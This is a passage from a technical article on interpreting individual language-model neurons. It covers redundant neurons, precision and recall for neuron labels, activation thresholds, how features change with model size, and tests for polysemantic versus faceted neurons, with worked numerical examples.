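Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate, meaning another neuron whose correlation with the selected one is above 0.7 or below −0.7. To measure the overlap between resamples, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets at random from the original examples, repeated the selection on each, and divided the number of neurons common to two selections by the number that appeared in either. For two sets of ten, a value of 0.47 means that six or seven neurons are the same. That is far above chance with 348,160 candidates, but three or four of the ten still depend on which examples were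 sampled.

The low agreement with the L2 penalty is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons and so lowers each one's rank. If ten identical neurons share a weight of 2, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a unique neuron with a weight of 0.5, although the group's total weight is four times as large. The last column is therefore mostly evidence that clusters of correlated neurons exist.

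The neurons selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Yet the probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so the information that predicts hallucinations carries over between datasets even where the selected neurons don't. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the original claim holds for detection, but not as a claim that the network represents hallucination in these particular neurons. They tested only two closely related models and describe their cut-offs, such as 0.7 for correlation, as rules of thumb.

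### Checking a selection

The simplest check is to look among the neurons left out for ones that correlate with each selected neuron. With 348,160 neurons with normally distributed activations and 1,000 examples, the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.16, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident. Such a value may still be ordinary for that network, so a researcher should compare the selected neurons with randomly chosen ones. The finding means less if most neurons have a close correlate.

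Repeating the selection on resampled data shows how often each neuron is selected, and a neuron selected in 95 of 100 runs is a much better candidate than one selected in 30. But resamples share many examples, so a separate dataset is a harder test. When comparing rankings, researchers should use the same classifier for all of them and include random and reversed rankings, as Antverg and Belinkov did.

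Gurnee and colleagues recommend finding redundant neurons by iterative pruning, which means removing the selected neurons and repeating the selection on the rest until the score drops. If F1 is 0.95 for the first set of three neurons, 0.94 for the second, 0.93 for the third and 0.70 for the fourth, at least nine neurons carry the feature in a usable form, and reporting only the first three would be misleading.

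For small k, a researcher can also try every combination. Fifty candidate neurons form only 19,600 sets of three, and a logistic regression on three neurons trains almost instantly. The researcher can then list every set that scores within, say, 0.01 of the best. If one neuron is in all of them, the evidence for that neuron is strong. Optimal search doesn't provide this list, because it returns only the best set, even when thousands of others are nearly as good.

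An alternative is the elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated neurons together. Gurnee and colleagues used it in adaptive thresholding, although the final cut to k neurons can still split a correlated group.

Redundant neurons can also make a pure union look like superposition. If two of three selected neurons respond to basketball and one to baseball, two neurons fire for every basketball player. The researcher should therefore group strongly correlated neurons and treat each group as one neuron when counting co-activations. The researcher must measure these correlations on ordinary text, because the choice of positive and negative examples in the probing dataset can make neurons for different properties correlate.

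## Using precision and recall to compare the probed feature with the neuron's own

After selecting a neuron, a researcher can compare the tokens on which it fires with those that carry the label, and use the neuron's errors to work out how its own feature differs from the probed one.

| Relation between the sets | Precision | Recall | What the neuron may respond to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two sets are the same | 1 | 1 | The probed feature |
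| The neuron's set contains the labelled set | Below 1 | 1 | A broader feature, or the probed feature plus unrelated ones |
| The labelled set contains the neuron's set | 1 | Below 1 | A narrower feature |
| Each set has tokens that the other lacks | Below 1 | Below 1 | A category with different borders, or a narrower feature plus unrelated ones |

Precision divides the number of tokens in both sets by the size of the neuron's set, and recall divides it by the size of the labelled set, so

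precision / recall = tokens with the label / tokens on which the neuron fires

Precision is higher than recall exactly when the neuron fires on fewer tokens than carry the label. Comparing the two measures therefore shows which set of tokens is larger, but not what the extra tokens are. If recall is high and precision is low, the extra tokens could be closely related to the labelled ones or unrelated to them. The neuron might also fire on nearly all tokens. A neuron that fires on 90% of all tokens has a recall of about 0.9 for any label unrelated to it, so recall means little until the researcher compares it with the neuron's overall firing rate.

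In the previous section's invented example, a neuron for one part of a union had a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, while a polysemantic neuron had a precision of ⅓ and a recall of 1. This contrast is less clear in real data. Suppose a fifth of the athletes in a dataset of people's names play basketball, and a neuron fires on all of them and on nobody else. For is_athlete, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2. If it also fires on other basketball words in ordinary text, as the sports neurons in the previous section did for their sports, its precision is low too, even though it has a single clear meaning.

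### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example that shows why a researcher needs both measures. The dataset has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three. The table gives scores for four possible labels for the neuron. The last column is intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do either.

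| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and recall alone cannot distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most and check whether a description fits them. This measures only precision, so it favours descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the neuron's activations as the truth and the label as the prediction.

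Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into a test of 18 measures. They made a correct label too narrow by removing half of its positives at random, or too broad by adding random new positives until it had about twice as many. A good measure's score should fall in both cases. For a neuron that matches the original label perfectly, the narrow label gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the broad label gives the reverse. F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases, so it shows that the label is wrong but not whether it is too narrow or too broad.

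Only five measures passed: F1, IoU, the area under the precision-recall curve, correlation, and cosine similarity. The last two use the size of the activations. Accuracy and AUROC failed, mainly because they handle rare features badly.

### Two neurons for verbs

Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in Pythia 6.9B. A search for is_passive_verb identified neuron 8915 in layer 8 (L8.N8915), which had high recall but low precision. It fired on all passive verbs, but also on prepositions next to them and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "written" in "the letter written by her". Many grammarians would call "written" passive there too, so some of the false positives may reflect the labelling scheme more than the neuron.

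A search for is_verb found L9.N7566, which had high precision and relatively low recall, though it fired on most verbs, especially infinitives. It did not fire on passive verbs, verbs that serve as adjectives, plural verbs at the root of a sentence, or past participles in certain grammatical roles. Each search therefore found a neuron that followed a consistent grammatical pattern, but neither pattern matched the labeled category. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a model's features to follow familiar human categories.

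The choice of negatives affects how much of this the scores can reveal. For features that only some tokens can have, such as verb tense, Gurnee and colleagues took the negatives from the same class of tokens, here other verbs. If they did the same for passive voice, the prepositions were not in the probing data, so they could not have lowered the neuron's precision. The researchers would have seen them only when looking at running text.

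High recall with low precision can mean that the neuron's feature is broader than the probed one, but superposition can produce the same pattern. All the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words such as "social security" had higher recall than precision, and they fired on unrelated phrases. Low recall with high precision usually suggests a narrower feature, although a sparse autoencoder latent can also look too narrow because of absorption, which a later section explains.

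### Sorting the errors and revising the label

To find out what the extra or missing tokens have in common, a researcher can use the following procedure:

1. Fix a threshold, run the network on ordinary text, and record every token that activates the neuron or carries the label.
2. Sort the false positives and false negatives into groups.
3. For each group, find the whole category in the text, including tokens on which the neuron does not fire, and calculate the share on which it does.
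4. Write a revised label that adds the categories the neuron covers and removes those on which it stays silent.
5. Score both the original and the revised label on new text.

Suppose the label is "passive verb" and 600 tokens in a text have it. The neuron fires on 1,000 tokens, 570 of which have the label. Its precision is 0.57, its recall is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.71. There are 430 false positives and 30 false negatives.

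In one version of the example, 380 of the 430 false positives are past participles that modify a noun. The text has 400 such participles, so the neuron fires on 95% of them, the same share as for passive verbs. A revised label that includes both categories covers 1,000 tokens, and the neuron fires on 950 of them. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95, which strongly suggests that the neuron has a single feature slightly broader than the original label.

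In the other version, the 430 false positives have nothing in common. The largest group is 40 of the text's 42 uses of the word "Tuesday". Adding these to the label raises precision only to 0.61, and reaching 0.95 would take a long list of further additions. Such a list would describe the neuron's activations without naming a feature, so the neuron is probably polysemantic. The original precision and recall are the same in both versions, so they cannot distinguish the two.

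Step 3 prevents a common mistake. In the first version, the 380 participles are all verbs, so a researcher who reads only the false positives might revise the label to "verb". The neuron's precision for that label is also 0.95, but if the text has 10,600 verbs, its recall is only 0.09.

| Revised label | Tokens with the label | Tokens in both sets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
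| Passive verbs (the original) | 600 | 570 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Passive verbs and participles that modify a noun | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All verbs | 10,600 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Passive verbs and "Tuesday" (second version) | 642 | 610 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Clustering can do part of the slow work of sorting hundreds of errors by hand. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) applies it to the examples that activate a neuron in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The examples fell into six clusters, which the paper treats as related but distinct behaviours of one neuron. Clustering identifies the groups, but deciding whether they are related takes separate tests, which the next section covers. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to a model's computation at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases, so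 even a neuron with unrelated groups may be unambiguous on any given token.

Sometimes the dataset lacks the right category. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a neuron in an image network that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. The dataset had no label for either, so two automatic methods returned related concepts such as "trader name". The remedy was to add the missing concept to the list and rerun the search, rather than rewrite the explanation by hand. The search discards a suggested concept if it fits the activations less well than the existing ones, which partly protects against wishful thinking by the researcher.

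### Overfitting the revised label

Revising a label to fit the errors can produce a near-perfect but meaningless score. Suppose the 430 unrelated false positives in the second version are all different words, each occurring once in the text. If a researcher added them all to the label, precision on the same text would be 1, recall 0.97 and F1 0.99.

Suppose that a new text of the same size contains the same number of passive verbs and each of the 430 words once, but the neuron fires on only 5% of those words. It again fires on 570 passive verbs and 430 other tokens. The revised label covers 1,030 tokens, of which about 592 activate the neuron. Precision is 0.59, recall is 0.57 and F1 is 0.58, worse than the original label's 0.71.

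This is why step 5 requires new text. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend that the data used to score an explanation not overlap with the data that produced it. If the researcher revises the label again after seeing the new scores, the new text has also been used for fitting, and the researcher needs another sample for the final score. The sample should also come from other documents, because neighbouring passages share names, topics and style.

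A successful revision also changes the question. A score of 0.95 for "passive verbs and participles that modify a noun" describes what this neuron responds to. It does not show whether the network has a feature for passive verbs alone, which another neuron or a combination of neurons might represent.

A researcher who needs to detect the original category gains little from relabelling and should usually let a probe combine more neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text without training them on labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

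### How the threshold changes a neuron's apparent breadth

The number of tokens a neuron fires on depends on the threshold. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the *Titanic*. It responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The table uses invented numbers for such a neuron, on a text with 100 tokens about the *Titanic* and 400 about other sea voyages. With a high threshold, the neuron fires on 90 of the *Titanic* tokens and 5 of the others, and with a low threshold it fires on all 500.

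| Threshold | Precision for "Titanic" | Recall for "Titanic" | Precision for "sea voyage" | Recall for "sea voyage" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Low | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the high threshold, the neuron looks like a good match for "Titanic" and much narrower than "sea voyage". With the low threshold, it looks much broader than "Titanic" and matches "sea voyage" perfectly. Cammarata also notes that the share of neurons that seem to represent only one feature depends on the weakest activations a researcher counts.

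The threshold can make a neuron look broader or narrower even if its errors are pure noise. Suppose the label applies to 20% of tokens, and the neuron's activations are normally distributed both on tokens with the label and on tokens without it, with the same spread and with means two standard deviations apart. If the probe's training gives both classes equal total weight, the threshold is halfway between the means. Recall is then 0.84 and precision is 0.57, so the neuron looks broader. Without the weighting, the threshold is higher, which lowers recall to 0.62 and raises precision to 0.77, so the neuron looks narrower.

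Gurnee and colleagues weighted the two classes equally, although only about 20% of the examples in their grammatical datasets were positive on average, so the weighting could explain some of L8.N8915's low precision. The inspection is better evidence, because noise would not single out prepositions and participles. Equal weighting favours recall, so the low recall of L9.N7566 is harder to dismiss as an artefact.

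Plotting the activations for each group of errors helps distinguish noise from a broader feature. A higher threshold removes many false positives caused by noise, which tend to be weak, but it barely changes precision if participles activate the neuron as strongly as passive verbs do.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for counting a neuron as active, but a reasonable choice is the range in which its activations affect the model most. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. The lowest activations matter because neurons in such models can also take large negative values. A researcher should therefore compare the label with the positive and negative activations separately, since the neuron may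 respond to different things in each direction.

Tigges and colleagues also found that they could describe a neuron more precisely the more strongly it fired. Given a written description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text contains few passages that closely resemble the activating ones, so a somewhat broader description could score equally well. For the neuron in the worked example, the test might not distinguish "verb participles" from "passive verbs and participles that modify a noun".

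Measures that use the full range of activations, such as correlation, do not require a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues compared measures on units with known functions, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit and a concept and checked whether the correct pairings ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation averaged 0.88 and F1 averaged 0.81. They think F1 did worse because turning activations into yes or no discards information and no single threshold suits all neurons. Correlation does not show whether a label is too broad or too narrow, so a researcher can also report precision and recall at several thresholds.

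### How features change with model size

The same label can match a neuron in one model and be too broad for the neurons of a larger one. Gurnee and colleagues conjecture that this happens through a process they call neuron splitting. For example, a small model might have one neuron for all words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

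Suppose a text has 600 tokens in capitals, of which 300 belong to abbreviations. In the small model, a neuron fires on 570 of the 600 and on 30 other tokens, so its precision and recall for "all capitals" are both 0.95. In the larger model, a neuron for abbreviations fires on 285 of the 300, on 10 other tokens in capitals and on 5 in lower case. For "all capitals", its precision is 0.98 but its recall is only 0.49, giving an F1 of 0.66. For "abbreviation in capitals", its precision and recall are both 0.95. A researcher who tested only the "all capitals" label might conclude that the larger model represents capitals less cleanly, although it makes a finer distinction.

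Gurnee and colleagues found mixed results. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average to predict a feature, especially for programming languages and facts about people. The number changed little for parts of speech and compound words, and for some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons. Splitting would explain this last result. Larger models also learn rarer features that smaller ones lack, and some of these get their own neurons, which has the opposite effect. An average over many features can therefore hide both processes. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that probing datasets may transfer poorly between models of different sizes.

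Several later studies fit the idea that neurons become more specific, though they test it in different ways. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looks for neurons that detect particular three-token sequences. A neuron qualifies if it fires at least 95% of the time when one of its sequences occurs (recall), has no more than 50 such sequences, and has at least 95% of its activations on them (precision). Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of sequences with a detector rose sharply at 30 billion parameters. These results don't show that any of the detectors came from splitting a broader one.

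The most systematic study of neurons and model size is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026). They ran pairs of independently trained models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's best match. For language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons therefore gives only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total shrinks.

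Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's effect on the output was on a few vocabulary tokens. The average concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. The texts that most activated the Rosetta neurons shifted towards code and mathematics. All the Pythia models trained on the same text, so greater exposure to code cannot explain the shift.

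Dravid and colleagues explain both trends as competition for neurons. In their model, the most important features get the cleanest neurons, and the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. If a network has N neurons and a limited capacity for keeping features separate, the number of features with a clean neuron grows as N^(1/β). The observed exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. Larger networks can isolate features further down the ranking, which tend to be rarer and more specialised. In this model, new narrow neurons can appear without any old neuron splitting.

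Two neurons that seem to represent the same feature can differ greatly. Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons in Pythia 6.9B that responded to JavaScript code, one of which was a Rosetta neuron. They used each neuron to pick functions from a collection in several programming languages, taking the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens, about the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The Rosetta neuron's selection had an F1 of 0.98. The other neuron's had an F1 of 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, because it favoured web code in general and languages similar to JavaScript.

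The selection was about as large as the labelled set, so precision and recall had to be nearly equal and could not have shown that the second neuron was broader. The researchers had to read the selected functions to see what the neuron responded to.

Cammarata reports something closer to splitting in image-recognition networks that differ in size by a factor of 300. Small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had many neurons for specific cars. Cammarata's essay is informal, and language models may behave differently.

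Splitting alone does not explain another change with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep active on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If one neuron for capitals split into three with separate meanings, a typical word in capitals would still activate only one of them. The increase therefore suggests that larger models also use more features per token, or more neurons per feature.

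Gurnee and colleagues proposed testing for splitting directly by predicting a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones. In the capitals example, a researcher would run both models on the same text and check whether the sum of three neurons in the larger model matches the small model's neuron much better than any one of the three does. Dravid and colleagues matched models of similar size, so they did not trace neurons from small models to large ones.

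Finer labels make a dataset more useful across model sizes. If each token in capitals is also labelled with the reason it is capitalized, a researcher can calculate recall separately for abbreviations, constants and shouting. Recall of about 0.5 on each suggests that the neuron is noisy or the threshold is too high, whereas 0.95 on abbreviations and almost zero on the others suggests that the neuron represents a narrower feature.

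## Testing whether a neuron responds to unrelated things

Precision and recall can show that a neuron fires on more than the probed feature. Before calling the neuron polysemantic, a researcher also has to find out what else it fires on and show that these things are unrelated. No single test is conclusive. Tests range from reading the texts that activate the neuron most, which takes minutes, to tracing which other neurons cause each firing and which ones it affects.

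### Top-activating examples

The usual first step is to run a large amount of text through the network and read the 20 or so passages in which the neuron fires most strongly. This list can leave out most of what the neuron does. For example, a neuron might fire on 1,000 tokens of legal Latin, with an average activation of 5, and on 10,000 tokens of recipes, with an average of 3. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 20 strongest activations are all above about 6, a value that recipes almost never reach. The list would contain only legal Latin, even though 91% of the firings are on recipes.

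The list also changes with the amount of text. The neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" is 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues charted its unrelated triggers on 300 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. On 10 billion tokens from the training portion, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A researcher with only this list would probably have concluded that the neuron detects a fragment of German.

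Rarity alone may explain the change. If those 16 cases were the only ones in the 10 billion tokens, a sample of 300 million would contain 0.48 of them on average, and 62% of such samples would contain none. There were probably more cases further down the list, so differences between the two portions may also have contributed.

A list of the 20 tokens that activate a neuron most strongly becomes less typical of the neuron as the corpus grows, because 20 tokens are one in 15 million in a corpus of 300 million but one in 500 million in a corpus of 10 billion. A random sample of firings from several ranges of activation is more representative.

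### Patterns in random directions

An obvious theme in a neuron's top examples may be weak evidence of what the neuron responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, tested this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. People read the sentences that most activated a neuron and looked for a common pattern. They found one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

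The readers were not simply imagining patterns, given the 14% figure, but the 82% figure means that finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

The choice of text is the other cause. Common datasets cover only a narrow part of all possible sentences, and neuron 221 appeared to have a different meaning in each dataset. Neurons had an average of 2.5 patterns each. Some of these patterns may be parts of one broader concept, but a researcher using a single dataset would have seen only one of them and might have called the neuron monosemantic.

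The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's output, so there is less reason to expect meaning in them than in neurons inside the MLP. In the compound-word test described earlier, MLP neurons did better than random mixtures. Comparing MLP neurons with random directions is still worthwhile because it takes little work, and without it a theme in the top examples would count as evidence that the neuron is meaningful.

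### Average activation per token

Averaging a neuron's activation separately for each vocabulary token includes all its firings, not only the strongest. In the invented example, the legal Latin tokens would average about 5 and the recipe tokens about 3, so both groups would stand out. Gurnee and colleagues used this test to show that their athlete neurons respond to sports in general.

The average hides triggers that depend on context. If "factors" follows "prime" in one of every 200 occurrences, and the neuron has an activation of 5 in those cases and 0 otherwise, its average for "factors" is 0.025. The German trigger would be even harder to see, because the letters "he" also occur in many other words.

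Splitting the averages by context helps if the researcher knows which contexts to compare. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. Gurnee and colleagues could see this because they calculated the neuron's average activation on "return" for each language. A researcher who does not know the relevant context can instead record the highest activation for each token, which keeps rare triggers visible, and then read the passages where it occurs.

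### Clustering the activating texts

Clustering can find groups of triggers without a list of contexts. A separate model turns each activating text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm groups texts with similar numbers. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, automate the whole procedure:

1. Run the network on web text in excerpts of 512 tokens and collect 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by the neuron's average activation.
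2. Sort the excerpts into five clusters.
3. Give a language model the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster, with the strongest tokens marked, and have it describe what they share.

This produces five descriptions per neuron. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between them, so despite its name it is low for polysemantic neurons and high for monosemantic ones. Seven people rated the coherence of the descriptions for eight units, and their ratings mostly agreed with the scores. One neuron in GPT-2 XL was polysemantic by both measures, with a human score of 0.40 and an automatic score of 0.38.

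Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The other methods write one description per neuron. GPT-Explain bases it on the texts that activate the neuron, and Output-Centric also uses the neuron's effect on the output.

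| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Taking the best of five scores gives PRISM an advantage. With only ten matching texts, an AUROC varies by about 0.09 by chance, so the best of five equally good descriptions would score about 0.1 above their average. The actual differences between best and average are 0.20 and 0.19, so roughly half could be chance. The rest suggests that some descriptions fit much better than others, as expected if a neuron responds to some of the five topics and only appears to respond to the others.

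PRISM always makes five clusters, whether a neuron has one meaning or twenty. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that five descriptions may miss important concepts and that a corpus may not contain rare triggers. PRISM also averages a neuron's activations over 512-token excerpts. If the neuron has an activation of 10 on one word and 0 elsewhere, the excerpt averages 0.02, while an excerpt with a weak activation of 0.1 on every token averages 0.1. The method may therefore miss the sharpest triggers of a neuron that also responds weakly to a topic.

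The number of clusters is a poor count of a neuron's meanings. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits with more specific triggers. In a small Gemma 3 model, it split two neurons into 24 subunits each. The first responds to web styling and conversational prose, and the second to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Many of the subunits may differ only slightly. A good score for a single description can also be misleading. Before the split, the second neuron scored 0.93 on an automatic test of its description.

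### Second meanings that never turn up

All of these tests can find only what the text contains. If a researcher reads n firings, chosen independently and at random, and all fit one meaning, a second meaning could still be too rare to have appeared. Let q be its share of the neuron's firings. The chance that all n samples miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

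(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, and ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so q ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the second meaning therefore accounts for less than about 3/n of the firings.

| Firings read | Largest share of a second meaning not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty examples are weak evidence even if they are a random sample. The 20 strongest activations are not a random sample, so the bound does not apply to them. A bound calculated from 300 firings is too low if they come from only 30 documents, because firings in the same document tend to have the same cause. In the worst case, the 300 firings are equivalent to only 30 independent ones, and the bound is 10%.

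Sampling a neuron's firings requires reading far fewer examples than sampling random tokens. If a neuron fires on one token in 1,000, reading 3,000 firings rules out a second meaning that occurs on more than one token in a million. Ruling it out by reading random tokens would take about three million of them. If the reader recognises the second meaning only half the time, the bound for n firings doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

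The bound holds only for the kind of text that was sampled. Suppose that on general web text, 999 of every 1,000 firings have the main meaning and one has a second meaning. In specialised text, the second meaning's triggers might be 100 times as common and the main meaning's a tenth as common. The same amount of specialised text would then produce about 100 firings of each kind, so precision would fall from 0.999 to about 0.5.

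Gurnee and colleagues recommend searching text in which the neuron's main feature should be rare. For a neuron that seems to respond to Go code, this might mean reading its strongest activations in cookbooks and court rulings. A few hundred activations there can reveal more about what else the neuron responds to than millions in Go code, where responses to the main feature would hide any others.

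### Polysemantic and faceted neurons

After finding several groups of triggers, the researcher has to decide whether they are related. A polysemantic neuron's groups are unrelated, whereas a faceted neuron's groups look different but belong to one concept. For example, Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. A clustering algorithm might put the hats in their own group, even though they are a facet of the same subject.

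People easily invent connections between unrelated things, so a proposed theme should predict which new words will activate the neuron. If a neuron fires on "Louvre", "Seine" and "baguette", the theme "Paris" predicts that it also fires on "Montmartre" and "Notre-Dame". Before running the network, the researcher can write down 50 such words and 50 similar words that don't fit the theme, such as the sights of Rome. A neuron that fires on 45 words from the first set and two from the second is probably faceted. If it fires on only three words from each set, the researcher probably invented the theme.

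A control measures how easily people find themes. The researcher mixes groups of triggers from different neurons and gives the mixtures to the same raters. If raters find a theme in 60% of the mixtures, finding one in 65% of real neurons is little evidence of facets.

Some neurons fall between the two kinds. Cammarata followed one that at first detected the letters "iy". As training continued, it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a tree branch that sprouts smaller branches. Each step is understandable, but someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call them unrelated. A probe for the letters "iy" would also give a false positive on "do it yourself".

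### Effect on the output words

A neuron's output can show whether different triggers serve the same purpose. When a neuron has the activation a, it adds a × w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's own column of the matrix W_out. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next. Ignoring everything in between, the neuron changes these scores by

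a × W_U w_out

Gurnee and colleagues applied this to neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones. The biggest increases were for words that often open a sentence, such as "Finally" and "However". The few lower-case tokens whose scores rose included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help the model produce web addresses, where a lower-case word follows a full stop. The inputs alone would not have suggested this second role.

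Some triggers of the *Titanic* neuron from the previous section seemed unrelated, but its output helps explain them. According to Cammarata, the neuron often detects that the word "boat" comes next, and the tool that judged the triggers missed this because it used only the preceding text.

The formula leaves out the later layers, which may use a neuron's output in other ways before the final output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to account for them. It estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final output, then averages this over many positions in many texts to get one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and designed a version that mostly leaves them out.

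The output test cannot show that a neuron has two sets of triggers, because w_out does not change with the input. The neuron promotes the same words whatever made it fire, and suppresses them when its activation is negative. Even if the words it promotes are all related, the neuron may fire on unrelated inputs.

Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 adds "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The two inputs share only the name. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

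### Grouping firings by circuit

The most demanding test traces the causes and effects of each firing. Tigges and colleagues do this for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For a firing in a given text, they identify the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Two firings belong to the same mode if they involve much the same neurons, even if the texts look different.

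The same w_out can have different effects depending on which later neurons are active, so this method separates cases that the output test merges. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. It is debatable whether that makes it polysemantic, because eastern Colorado is known for its tornadoes.

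The number of modes depends on the clustering settings, as with clusters of texts. A single meaning can also produce several modes, for example if a network recognises the same idiom in English and French through different neurons. A mode found only in unsampled text will not appear, so the 3/n bound applies here too.

Redundancy is another difficulty. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that influence predictions together. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted word. They did this for ten million prompts, linked neurons that were important on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, and divided the resulting graph into communities.

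One community consists of six neurons that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". To test it, Shilov and colleagues removed neurons and measured how far the predicted probabilities shifted, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on random prompts ending in "an". The median was 0.053 when they instead kept these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers.

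Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, because they redundantly promote the same outcome. A researcher who switched off only one might therefore conclude that it has no role after "an". Tracing its circuit would be more reliable if the researcher measured each neuron's contribution with the others still in place.

The communities cannot show whether a neuron has several roles, because the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community at each setting. A neuron with two unrelated roles ends up in whichever community it has stronger ties to, or in neither. The method also leaves most predictions unexplained. A community of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for the contributions of at least 12 layers on 3.3%.

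### The dispute of late 2026

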